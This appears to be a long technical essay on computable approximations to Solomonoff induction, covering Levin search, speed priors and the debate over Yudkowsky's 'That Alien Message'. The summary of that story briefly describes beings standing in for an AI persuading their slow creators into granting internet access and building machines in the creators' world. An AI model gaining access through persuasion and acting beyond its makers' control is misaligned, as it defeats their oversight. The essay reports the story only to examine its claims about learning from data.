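The user of a limit-computable predictor can stop the algorithm at any moment and read off its current guess, but no general rule gives the time needed to reach a good one. If a program could compute that time for every string and every margin of error, we could run the algorithm that long and read off the answer. Solomonoff induction would then be computable, which it is not.

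Sterkenburg describes two options for the user, both unsatisfactory. The user may stop according to some computable rule, such as "run for a million steps, then answer". The rule and the algorithm then together form a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. Or the user may decide when to stop without following any computable rule, but then ordinary computation is no longer enough to obtain the predictions.

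How much this matters in practice depends on where the data come from, because the defeating sequence is built from the predictor's own outputs. Tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on what a forecasting program printed, so there is no particular reason to expect the weather to follow the sequence that defeats the program. Share prices might follow it if other traders had a copy of the program and enough computing power to run it first. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all computable data, but it leaves open how well a computable predictor does on most of the data people care about.

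### Time-bounded induction

The usual substitute for the exact method sets a maximum program length N and running time T. One simple version lists all programs of up to N bits. Before each new bit, it gives every program the data so far and T steps to return a probability for the next bit. It drops any program that runs out of time and averages the remaining answers, weighting each program by 2^(−length) times the probability it gave to the data so far.

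A program also drops out if it gives zero probability to something that then happens. If every program dropped out, there would be no prediction, so it makes sense to include a short program that always answers 1/2.

The regret bound still holds, because its proof works for a finite list of predictors as well as for an infinite one. If a predictor has a K-bit program that stays within both limits, the total loss of time-bounded induction exceeds that predictor's by at most K bits, on any data of any length. For example, the program that always answers 1/2 loses 1,000 bits on a thousand bits of data, so if it is 10 bits long, time-bounded induction loses at most 1,010 bits.

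We lose any such guarantee against predictors outside the limits. If the best predictor has a program of N + 1 bits, or needs T + 1 steps for some of its answers, time-bounded induction may never learn to match it, though some other program on the list may happen to do almost as well.

We also lose convergence on all computable sequences, since time-bounded induction is computable and Putnam's construction applies to it. The program that generates the defeating sequence need not be long. It contains the code for time-bounded induction, the numbers N and T, and an instruction to print the less likely bit. If N is large enough for this program to fit, only its running time can keep it off the list, because otherwise the regret bound would limit the loss. And it is indeed slow, because it has to run the entire time-bounded predictor before it prints each bit. (Speed priors, which give less weight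 to slower programs, treat running time as a matter of degree instead of setting a cutoff.)

There are about 2^N programs of up to N bits, and each may run for T steps, so the method takes about 2^N × T steps per prediction. AIXItl's computation time has the same form. For N = 100 and T = 1,000, each prediction takes about 10^33 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 million years to predict one bit. The time doubles with each bit added to N but grows only in proportion to T.

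This is the amount of computation needed to run every program separately. That does not prove that other ways of getting similar predictions need as much, and a designer who knows something about the data can often leave out most of the programs.

### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Neth argued in a 2023 article, which Sterkenburg discusses, that the standard answers to the two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction don't work together. The first problem is that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that predictors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, with probability 1 if the source is computable. The second problem is that nobody can compute it, and defenders reply that one can use a computable approximation. Neth's objection is that two computable approximations need not come to agree.

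Suppose two people use time-bounded induction with N = 30 but choose different machines. The program for 010101… takes 5 bits on the first machine and 40 bits on the second, so it isn't on the second person's list. After a million alternating bits, the first person is almost certain of the next bit. The second may still give it probability 1/2 if no program on their list captures the pattern, and more data of the same kind won't help. With the exact predictor, the choice of machine would have added at most 40 bits to the second person's total loss.

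The cause is Putnam's result that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Each bit of that sequence at least halves the probability the predictor gives it. Different approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, but the theorem on agreement requires predictors to give probability zero to the same events.

One reply is to accept only approximations that agree on what is possible. Neth responds that any such group of approximations would have to exclude some computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. Another reply is that the approximation is only a calculating tool, and the person's real probabilities are the exact, uncomputable ones. Neth doubts that a physical person or machine could have uncomputable probabilities, since it can only represent and act on what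 it can compute. People who already regard a prior as a set of personal assumptions don't need either reply, because they never expected everyone to agree.

I think Neth is right that the two standard answers conflict, at least if the goal is one objective standard for everyone. The conflict matters less to someone who has built a particular time-bounded predictor, since the regret bound still holds for everything within the predictor's limits. A translator program can also partly remedy the disagreement between machines. If a translator of c bits converts the first machine's programs to run on the second, the second person can raise N by c and allow enough extra time for the translation. Their list then includes everything on the first person's, and their total loss exceeds the first person's by only about c bits.

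But raising N by c multiplies the number of programs by 2^c. A ten-bit translator would make each prediction take about a thousand times as much computation, not counting the extra running time. A 2,000-bit translator would multiply the computation by 2^2,000, or about 10^602.

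## What is proved about Levin search and its running time

Levin search raises its limits on program length and running time together until it finds an answer. Time-bounded induction instead requires someone to choose both limits in advance. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search solves it in about t × 2^l steps, even if no one knows that program.

### The algorithm

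Hutter points out that if we don't know which of two methods for a problem is faster, we can run both side by side, each at half speed, and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone, which is often worthwhile. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* mentions depth-first and breadth-first search, two standard ways of exploring a tree of possibilities, where choosing the wrong one can slow a search by a factor of 10,000 or more.

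Levin search extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time, and a program of l bits gets the fraction 2^(−l). On a computer that runs one program at a time, the search proceeds in phases:

```
for i = 1, 2, 3, …
    for every program p of length l ≤ i
        run p from its beginning for at most 2^(i − l) steps,
            counting the steps spent checking what it prints
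        if an answer passes the check, print it and stop
```

The time available doubles with each phase. A program that runs forever doesn't stall the search, because the search interrupts it when it has used its share of the time.

For example, a solver that is 3 bits long and needs 5 steps gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 in phase 4 and 4 in phase 5, so it fails each time. In phase 6 it gets 8 steps and succeeds. If each phase i takes at most 2^i steps, the six phases take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps.

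### Why the bound holds

The limit of 2^i steps per phase holds if no program is the beginning of another, which a designer can arrange by having every program mark its own end. If fair coin flips choose the bits, a program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). No series of flips can produce two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In phase i each program gets 2^i × 2^(−l) steps, so the whole phase takes at most 2^i. Without this condition, there could be 2^l programs of every length l. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that phase i would then take i × 2^i steps.

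Now take a solver of l bits that needs t steps, including the check of its answer. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase k that gives it at least t steps. Its share in the phase before was less than t, so its share in phase k is less than 2t, and phase k as a whole takes fewer than 2t × 2^l steps. The earlier phases together add less than the same amount again. Therefore

total steps < 4 × t × 2^l

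One factor of 2 comes from overshooting the time the solver needs, and the other from repeating the work of earlier phases.

Other papers give smaller constants. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) presents a proof by Solomonoff that gets a factor of 2 by assuming that the solver finishes exactly when its share of the last phase runs out. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) has no extra factor because it assumes a machine that truly runs all programs in parallel and never restarts them.

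The bound holds for every solver, so the one with the smallest t × 2^l sets the limit. The search would take about 10^21 steps to find a 30-bit program that needs 10^12 steps to run. If a 50-bit program solves the same problem in 1,000 steps, the search finds it after about 10^18 steps.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If a program factors n-bit numbers in n^3 steps, Levin search needs at most a constant times n^3 steps too, apart from the checking. This has a strange consequence for NP-complete problems. Nobody knows whether they have a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If they do, Levin search is already such a method for every instance that has a solution. (When there is no solution, the plain search never stops.)

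A constant factor can still be too large for this to matter. Suppose a 100-bit program finds n-bit answers in n^3 steps, while trying every possible answer takes 2^n. Ignoring the small constant and the time spent checking answers, Levin search becomes faster than trying every answer only when n reaches about 121, and by then both need more than 10^36 steps.

Hutter describes an even simpler schedule, in which the first program on a list runs every second step, the next program runs every second step that remains, and so on. If the program that solves the problem is the millionth on the list, it runs slower by a factor of 2^1,000,000. Yet Hutter shows that the schedule is slower than Levin search by at most a fixed factor, because Levin search is itself a program on the list.

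For a single problem, the search may also stop at a program that stores the answer. Every n-bit answer has such a program, somewhat longer than n bits. The search can therefore succeed without finding a general method, and its result may not help solve the next problem.

### How long a program can the search reach?

The table gives t × 2^l for a solver that takes 1,000 steps and omits the factor of up to 4. The last column assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second.

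| Length of the solver | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^9 | a billionth of a second |
| 50 bits | 10^18 | about a second |
| 75 bits | 4 × 10^25 | about 14 months |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 40 million years |

We can also calculate the longest solver that a given computing budget reaches. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, lists Grok 4, a language model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models may have used more. If each operation runs one program step, that budget reaches solvers of about 79 bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history, which would reach about 389 bits. Neither source gives these lengths; we calculated them by dividing each budget by 1,000 and taking the base-2 logarithm. The factor of 4 would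 lower each by two bits.

On a machine with 32 instructions, each instruction takes five bits, so 79 bits encode about 15 instructions and 389 bits encode about 77. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, the program length the search can reach grows by only 2.3 bits per year, so getting from 79 to 100 bits would take about nine years.

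All of this applies to unguided search, which starts from nothing and gives programs of the same length equal shares of the running time. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considers a 400-bit solution quite impossible to find this way in the observed universe. Solomonoff proposed storing the solutions to earlier problems so that new programs can call them by short names. If a 60-bit solver shrinks to 35 bits because it can call a stored routine, the search becomes 2^25, or about 34 million, times faster. Özkural shows that reuse speeds up the search by at most a factor of two for each bit of information the old and new solutions share, minus the time spent on storing and recalling. Builders of working searchers have relied on such reuse and on languages designed to make useful programs short.

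The choice of machine matters more for Levin search than for Solomonoff induction. If the right program is ten bits longer on one machine than on another, the bound on Levin search's running time is about a thousand times larger, while the bound on Solomonoff induction's log loss is only ten bits larger.

### Why answers must be quick to check

Some programs print wrong answers, so the search has to check every output. Each check uses up part of the program's share of the running time. Suppose a 20-bit solver finds the answer in 1,000 steps but checking it takes a million. The solver then needs 1,001,000 steps to succeed, and the bound on the search's running time rises from about 10^9 steps to about 10^12. The check must also be reliable, since the search stops at the first answer that passes.

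Hutter's example of an unsuitable problem is multiplying two large matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method for grids with n rows takes about 2n^3 steps, and cleverer methods take on the order of n^2.81 or fewer. Hutter knew of no way to check a proposed product faster than about n^2.81 steps, so Levin search could not reveal a multiplication method that beats this. (A faster check exists that uses random numbers, but it has a small chance of passing a wrong product.)

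Some questions don't have checkable answers. An example is enough to prove that a set of logical conditions can be satisfied, but when the conditions can't be satisfied, there may be no short proof of that.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter removed the need for a check by searching through proofs as well as programs. His algorithm starts from a formal definition of the right answers, which may be a correct but very slow program. It then does three things at the same time:

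1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic. Whenever a proof establishes that some program always gives the right answers, and that a certain formula limits its running time, the algorithm adds the program and the formula to a list.
2. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
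3. It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

The output needs no check, because the algorithm runs only programs that it has already proved correct. Let p be any program with such a proof, let t be its proven time limit on the input, and let s be the number of steps it takes to calculate that limit. Hutter proves that his algorithm needs at most

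5t + d × s + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The 5 comes from doubling and restarting, which cost a factor of up to 4 here as they do in Levin search. Since only 80% of the time goes to running the chosen program, the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5.

Suppose that some undiscovered method can be proved to multiply matrices in about n^2 × log n steps. Hutter's algorithm would then take at most five times as long as that method, plus the other two terms.

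The added constants are enormous, as Hutter admits. The constant c is 40 × 2^(m+1), times a number on the order of m^2, where m is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. The program has to appear in the proof, so the proof is normally longer than the program. The exponential constant is therefore larger, but it is added to the running time instead of multiplying it. This helps only when the input is so large that t is much larger than c.

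The factor of 5 also requires a time limit that is quick to calculate. If the only way to calculate it is to run the program and count the steps, then s is as large as t and the factor becomes 5 + d. Since d is at least 40 × 2^l, the factor is again like Levin's. The guarantee also excludes programs that are correct and fast but cannot be proved to be so. This restriction lets Hutter avoid contradicting a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones.

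Chedid proposes a simpler algorithm that also searches through proofs, and claims a running time on the order of m^2 × t with no added constant. But he assumes that the search's time budget, which doubles each round, is no larger than t when the search ends. Writing out a proof of m bits requires a budget of about m × 2^m steps, so the assumption fails unless t is at least that large, and the running time still includes an added constant.

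### Levin complexity and speed priors

Levin search suggests a measure of complexity that takes time into account. The Levin complexity of an object x is

Kt(x) = the smallest l(p) + log₂ t(p) among programs p that output x

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. Suppose a string has a 30-bit program that takes a billion steps and a 40-bit program that takes 1,000. The first costs 30 + 30 = 60 and the second 40 + 10 = 50, so Levin complexity favours the second, while Kolmogorov complexity favours the first.

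Levin search first prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. Kt(x) is therefore computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because we can run the phases until x appears. It must appear eventually, since some program stores x and prints it.

A speed prior gives each program a weight that falls with its running time as well as its length. Filan and colleagues define theirs as

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) / t(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

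Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI* that if a machine computes the data we observe, it presumably has limited resources. He therefore assumed that the total prior probability of all data that no program can compute within t steps should be at most a constant divided by t. Both priors meet this condition.

Schmidhuber's version penalises length twice, giving a program of length l and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2l)/t. This follows from his description of it as a game with a fair coin. Each new bit of the program takes one flip to choose and halves the time the program may run. Restoring that time requires another flip to land heads, so each bit divides the program's weight by four.

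The dominance argument behind Solomonoff induction's guarantee also works here. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n^2 steps. Its weight in Filan and colleagues' prior is 2^(−100)/n^2, so the total log loss is at most 100 + 2 × log₂ n bits. That is about 140 bits for a sequence of a million bits and 160 for a billion. Exact Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits at any length, but the gap between the two bounds grows very slowly.

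Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Over n predictions, the expected number of errors is at most on the order of √(n × log n) more than that of someone who knows the source. They could not prove this bound for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect it is false there. A program that prints n coin flips has to contain them, so the double penalty allows a loss of about 2n bits, whereas always answering 1/2 would lose n bits.

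| | Universal prior | Filan and colleagues' speed prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | 2^(−l) | 2^(−l)/t | about 2^(−2l)/t |
| Limit on log loss if an l-bit program prints the data in t steps | l | l + log₂ t | 2l + log₂ t, plus a constant |
| Guarantee for random sources | any computable source | sources that are quick to estimate | none known |
| Time to compute, for any data | not computable | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential |
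| Time to compute, if a polynomial-time program prints the data | not computable | at most exponential | polynomial |

"Exponential" time grows like 2^n, where n is the length of the data, and "doubly exponential" time grows like 2^(2^n). With no hidden constants, ten bits of data would take about 1,000 steps in exponential time and about 10^308 in doubly exponential time. The times differ because long programs matter more in Filan and colleagues' prior. Their bounds guarantee that the neglected programs have a total weight below 0.01 after 7 phases of the search for Schmidhuber's prior and after 199 phases for their own.

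No program can calculate either speed prior in polynomial time for all data, even to within a small percentage. The proof uses Putnam's construction again. If such a program existed, it could be used to print, in polynomial time, a sequence on which that prior's predictions are always wrong. This is impossible, because both priors make few errors on any sequence that can be printed in polynomial time.

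Prediction with a speed prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but it still takes too long to be practical. Filan and colleagues regard their speed prior as more general than a predictor that Vladimir Vovk described in 1989, which runs in polynomial time but covers only sources within limits fixed beforehand.

### What a quantum computer would gain

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find one item among N unsorted possibilities in about √N steps, where an ordinary computer needs on the order of N. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) applies a related method, quantum counting, to a simplified speed prior, which for n bits of data counts only programs of exactly n bits. An ordinary computer has to try all 2^n programs to find how many print the data, while quantum counting can estimate the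 number in about 2^(n/2) trials. For n = 100, that is about 10^15 trials instead of 10^30.

Catt and Hutter also tried for an exponential gain by running all the programs in superposition and repeatedly measuring how often the data appear. But the fraction of programs that print the data may be as small as 2^(−n), and measuring such a fraction accurately takes on the order of 2^(2n) repetitions, which is worse than trying every program. They conjecture, but have not proved, that computing their simplified prior is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose answers are quick to check. If so, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm is very unlikely. They also describe an altered prior that a quantum computer could calculate exponentially faster, but nobody has shown that its predictions resemble those of the original.

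Grover's algorithm would help Levin search in a similar way, since finding a solver of a given length and running time means searching through a list of programs. The factor 2^l would fall to about 2^(l/2), so the same number of steps could find solvers roughly twice as long. With 5 × 10^26 quantum steps, each doing the work of an ordinary one, the length limit for solvers that run for 1,000 steps would rise from about 79 bits to about 157. Finding a 200-bit solver with that running time would still take about 10^33 steps.

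## Thought experiments on how much can be learned from a few observations

A search that tries every program can't reach long ones, but a reasoner that searches more cleverly might. The best-known answer to how much such a reasoner could learn from a few observations is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In the story, a civilisation works out the physics of another universe from a handful of pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

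### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand has Einstein's talent. One night the stars begin changing brightness, about one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and some dim, so astronomers can record the changes as a sequence of bits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

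People find the format by looking for repetition. The first two groups of 32 bits differ in only 7 places, whereas unrelated groups would differ in about 16. After 512 such groups, the message approximately repeats itself. The data therefore form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

After years of work, two theories remain. Either the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit the data they were built on, teachers show gifted students just the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The second grid, which arrives ten years later, fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. A third grid, after another ten years, shows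 how the movements change over time and leads to a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect.

The grids stand for video frames, the humans for an AI, and the slow-thinking senders for the people who built it. The humans then work out the senders' psychology, gain access to the senders' internet through persuasion, and build machines in their world. This takes half a billion years of the humans' time, which is three days for the senders.

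Some readers objected that the humans bring their experience and thousands of years of science to the message, while an AI that had seen only a few frames would have nothing to compare them with. One commenter replied that an AI with even read-only access to the internet would have all of that knowledge too. That is true, but such an AI has already learned from an enormous amount of data, so its success would be little evidence of what can be learned from three frames.

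Yudkowsky also wrote both the message and its solution. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, which several readers brought up, scientists largely fail to decode a similar message. A story like Yudkowsky's can weaken the intuition that half a megabyte is too little to learn physics from, but it can't show how many theories would fit a real message equally well, because the author decides how many fit the fictional one.

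### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky was answering people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far higher than they imagine. As he states it, one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and those that predict a 1 hold a share p of the total weight. With probability p the bit is a 1, which removes the share 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is a 0, which removes the share p. The expected share removed is

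p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 1/2. A single surprising bit can remove more. In the hand-worked example, the second bit eliminated "Zeros" and with it 71% of the weight, although the expected share was only 41%.

If each bit halved the possibilities, 1,000 bits could single out a theory with a 1,000-bit program. The grid in the story has about 4,000 times as many bits, and one uncompressed video frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 22 million. The laws of physics may well fit into far fewer bits than that, so the limit doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

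Real data rarely come close to halving the possibilities with every bit. Yudkowsky himself adds that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The question is therefore whether three frames of a falling apple have any correlation with general relativity.

### What "under consideration" means

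Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

Exact Solomonoff induction trivially includes general relativity among its hypotheses without any data from the apple, because it gives some weight to every computable theory from the start. These theories include programs that simulate general relativity as accurately as the pixels require, programs in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and programs in which the apple turns into a pear in the fourth frame.

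The claim is substantial for a reasoner with finite computation, which can consider only some theories. Besides the equations of gravity, a program that predicts pixels has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a camera, and how the camera turns light into numbers. One participant in a 2022 forum debate about the story estimated that even a very compact ray tracer, a program that draws a three-dimensional scene by following rays of light, takes about 64 bytes, or 512 bits. An unguided Levin search that used all the computation the observable universe can have performed would reach programs of only about 389 bits.

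A finite superintelligence would therefore have to build its theories from partial patterns, as the people in the story do. No theorem about Solomonoff induction or Levin search establishes how well this can work. The error bounds limit the losses of a predictor that already has a good program on its list, but a finite reasoner first has to think of the program.

### What three frames contain

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers one millimetre. An apple released at the first frame falls 5.5 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. It falls 10.9 mm further in the second interval than in the first. This difference, about 11 pixels, is the only evidence of acceleration in the apple's positions. If each position could be off by half a pixel, the difference could be off by two pixels, or almost 20%.

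Three frames give three positions, just enough to calculate a starting point, a speed and an acceleration. Testing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame.

The relativistic correction to gravity at the Earth's surface is roughly

GM/(rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^(−10)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 21.8 mm, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^(−11) metres, less than a third of the radius of a hydrogen atom. A camera would need pixels more than 60 million times finer to register it. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, because an observer who doesn't already know the Earth's mass would put the difference down to a slightly heavier or lighter planet. Corrections that depend on the apple's speed are harder to explain away like this, but at 0.65 metres per second they are only about 5 parts in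 10^18.

The two theories therefore predict the same pixels. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor after every bit, so the ratio between them never changes. If the program for a world with general relativity is 20 bits longer than the one for a Newtonian world, Newton's theory is about a million times more probable before the first frame, and still is after the thousandth. If the relativistic program is shorter, general relativity is more probable from the start. The video can make both theories more probable by eliminating rivals, but any preference between the two comes from the prior.

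### titotal's objections and the replies

The most detailed criticism of the claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. Yudkowsky had suggested that the way the grass bends might be enough. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might only mean inventing the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's law. titotal thinks what matters is whether the frames give the AI knowledge it could use.

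titotal accepts that the first few images would reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle move further across the picture than points near its edge, and details vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this an AI might infer a solid object in three dimensions. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 didn't.

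Newton's law of gravity is already hard to get from such a video. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is under 3 × 10^(−12) newtons, while a gentle breeze exerts about 0.02 newtons on an apple. The attraction would move each apple only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, even after correcting titotal's figure for the acceleration, which is about ten times too low. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he used a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

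To explain the fall by attraction, an observer must assume an unseen body about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Other explanations need no such body. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Commenters replied that a reasoner would expect the world to extend beyond the picture, so a planet outside the frame isn't a strange idea once the reasoner is considering attraction between masses. They added that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that this made the law worth considering, but asked what in three frames would show that gravity varies with distance at all, and nothing in the apple's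 motion does.

There is no reason to consider general relativity, titotal argues, when simpler physics explains everything in the video. The observations that supported the theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an older estimate), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

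The best reply in the comments is that the video doesn't favour Newton's theory either. Newton's theory is the default only if it is simpler, and to someone fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces, general relativity might be about as simple. titotal asked which theory would take fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter answered that this confuses a speed prior with Solomonoff's prior, since we can believe one theory and still calculate with an approximation that takes less computation. Solomonoff's prior does ignore running time, but it weighs programs that print the data, so a program's length includes the code that solves the equations as well as the equations. Neither side measured the lengths of the two programs, and how strongly the prior favours one theory over the other depends on them.

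The history of general relativity partly supports both sides. According to *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), nobody in 1915 had thought of most of the phenomena that have since confirmed the theory, and almost nobody except Einstein thought that Mercury's orbit called for new physics. He did not need many anomalies, but he had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, evidence that the speed of light is constant, and more than two centuries of planetary astronomy that agreed with Newton. titotal accepts that general relativity could count as the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, but an observer with three frames would know none of it.

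Several commenters looked for evidence in the light instead of the motion. Water drops on the apple bend light, a lens spreads its colours, and sunlight has a characteristic spectrum, so a clever observer might infer electromagnetism from optics, and then relativity from electromagnetism. titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum. Readers of the original story had a similar discussion in 2008. One listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the composition of the planet. Another replied that each inference assumes one already knows about gravity, minerals or optics. Even calculating the strength of gravity in ordinary units requires knowing the rock's size and the time between frames.

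A more abstract suggestion was that the mere existence of the picture is evidence about physics. Apples and camera-makers require stable matter and chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world might not support. This is a reasonable argument for quantum physics, on which chemistry depends, but a much weaker one for general relativity. titotal had also anticipated it by using computer graphics for both images in the critique. The software behind them contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A commenter answered that whoever made the graphics must still live in some universe that supports intelligent life. The AI would then be making inferences about its makers' world with even less evidence.

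One comment raises a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's claim than anything in the critique. The universal prior counts every bit of a program equally, whether it describes the laws of physics or the "bridge rules" that connect those laws to particular pixels. The bridge rules are probably much longer than the laws. Suppose the true physics takes 1,000 bits and needs another 100,000 to locate this camera and this apple. A made-up physics of coloured patches on a flat screen might take 5,000 bits and need only 90,000 to fill in the details. It would then be 6,000 bits shorter in total and get 2^6,000 times as much weight. More data could reverse the order, because the true laws would explain new scenes that the patches could not, but three frames of one scene may not be enough. A defender of the claim guessed that the true laws and their bridge rules would together fit into about a megabyte.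 Three uncompressed frames hold about eight megabytes, but part of that is camera noise, which doesn't favour either theory.

### An unknown file

Readers of the story had asked for a practical test since 2008, and the forum LessWrong held one with *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022). The post gave participants a binary file of 16,760 bytes, with only a fictional explanation that a friend at NASA had sent it. Participants could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that generated the file, ideally with a short program, but they needed only two days.

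The bytes showed a pattern that repeated every eight bytes. A participant called gjm recognised each block of eight as a number in double-precision floating point, the standard format in which computers store decimals. Read this way, the file began with short decimals: 1.3, then 2.1, −0.5 and 0.65. Others noticed that some numbers were followed by their own negatives, and that later numbers seemed to depend on much earlier ones. Another participant, harfe, saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, experimented further, and found the full rule:

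1. Start with the numbers 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and read from the front of the list.
2. Take the next two numbers, x and y. If either is above 2 or below −2, add x/2 to the end of the list and move forward by one.
3. Otherwise add xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end, and move forward by two.
4. Stop when the list has 2,095 numbers.

The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1. Since 2.1 is above 2, the rule adds 0.65. The next pair, 2.1 and −0.5, adds 1.05 in the same way. Then −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. harfe's program reproduced the file exactly.

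Zip compression had reduced the file only to about 10,000 bytes, 59% of its original size, while harfe's program is a few hundred characters long. Levin search would not have found the program, because an unguided search would take more than 10^45 steps even if a compact language could shrink the program to 150 bits. People found it because they could guess one part at a time and check each guess before making the next.

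They also shared a great deal with the person who made the puzzle. They knew the number format, and because they count in tens, they could see that 1.3 and 2.1 were round numbers. One sceptic had argued in the earlier debate that people couldn't decode arbitrary files, in which the format itself is ambiguous, and was disappointed by the puzzle. In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser counted the result as evidence of the power of intelligence but agreed that the puzzle had been too easy and regretted using a standard format. The file also contained every number the process had produced, whereas real observations are usually a few measurements of a much larger system. A photograph of an apple, for example, doesn't list the intermediate steps of the physics behind it.

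A follow-up puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, removed these advantages. Its program was about as long and complicated as harfe's, used only whole-number arithmetic, basic logic and lists, and took nearly ten minutes to run. The puzzle's author expected nobody to find the program, and partly meant to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. The author thought the first puzzle was easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones and the numbers themselves were easy to pick out.

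The two files must have similar Kolmogorov complexity, since their programs are about equally long. Their Levin complexity can't differ much either, because even if the new program ran 60,000 times as long as the old one, that would add only 16 bits.

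## Experiments with program search and small universal agents

Levin search can check only complete answers, not the partial guesses that helped people solve the first alien-message puzzle. So researchers who wanted to run it started with tasks that programs only a few instructions long can solve.

### Finding a network's weights from three examples

Schmidhuber (1995), in *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, used Levin search to find the weights of a small neural network (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs). In one task, the network had to count the ones among 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the search had three examples to learn from. This network adds up its weighted inputs, so it is right for every combination of inputs only if all 100 weights equal 1.

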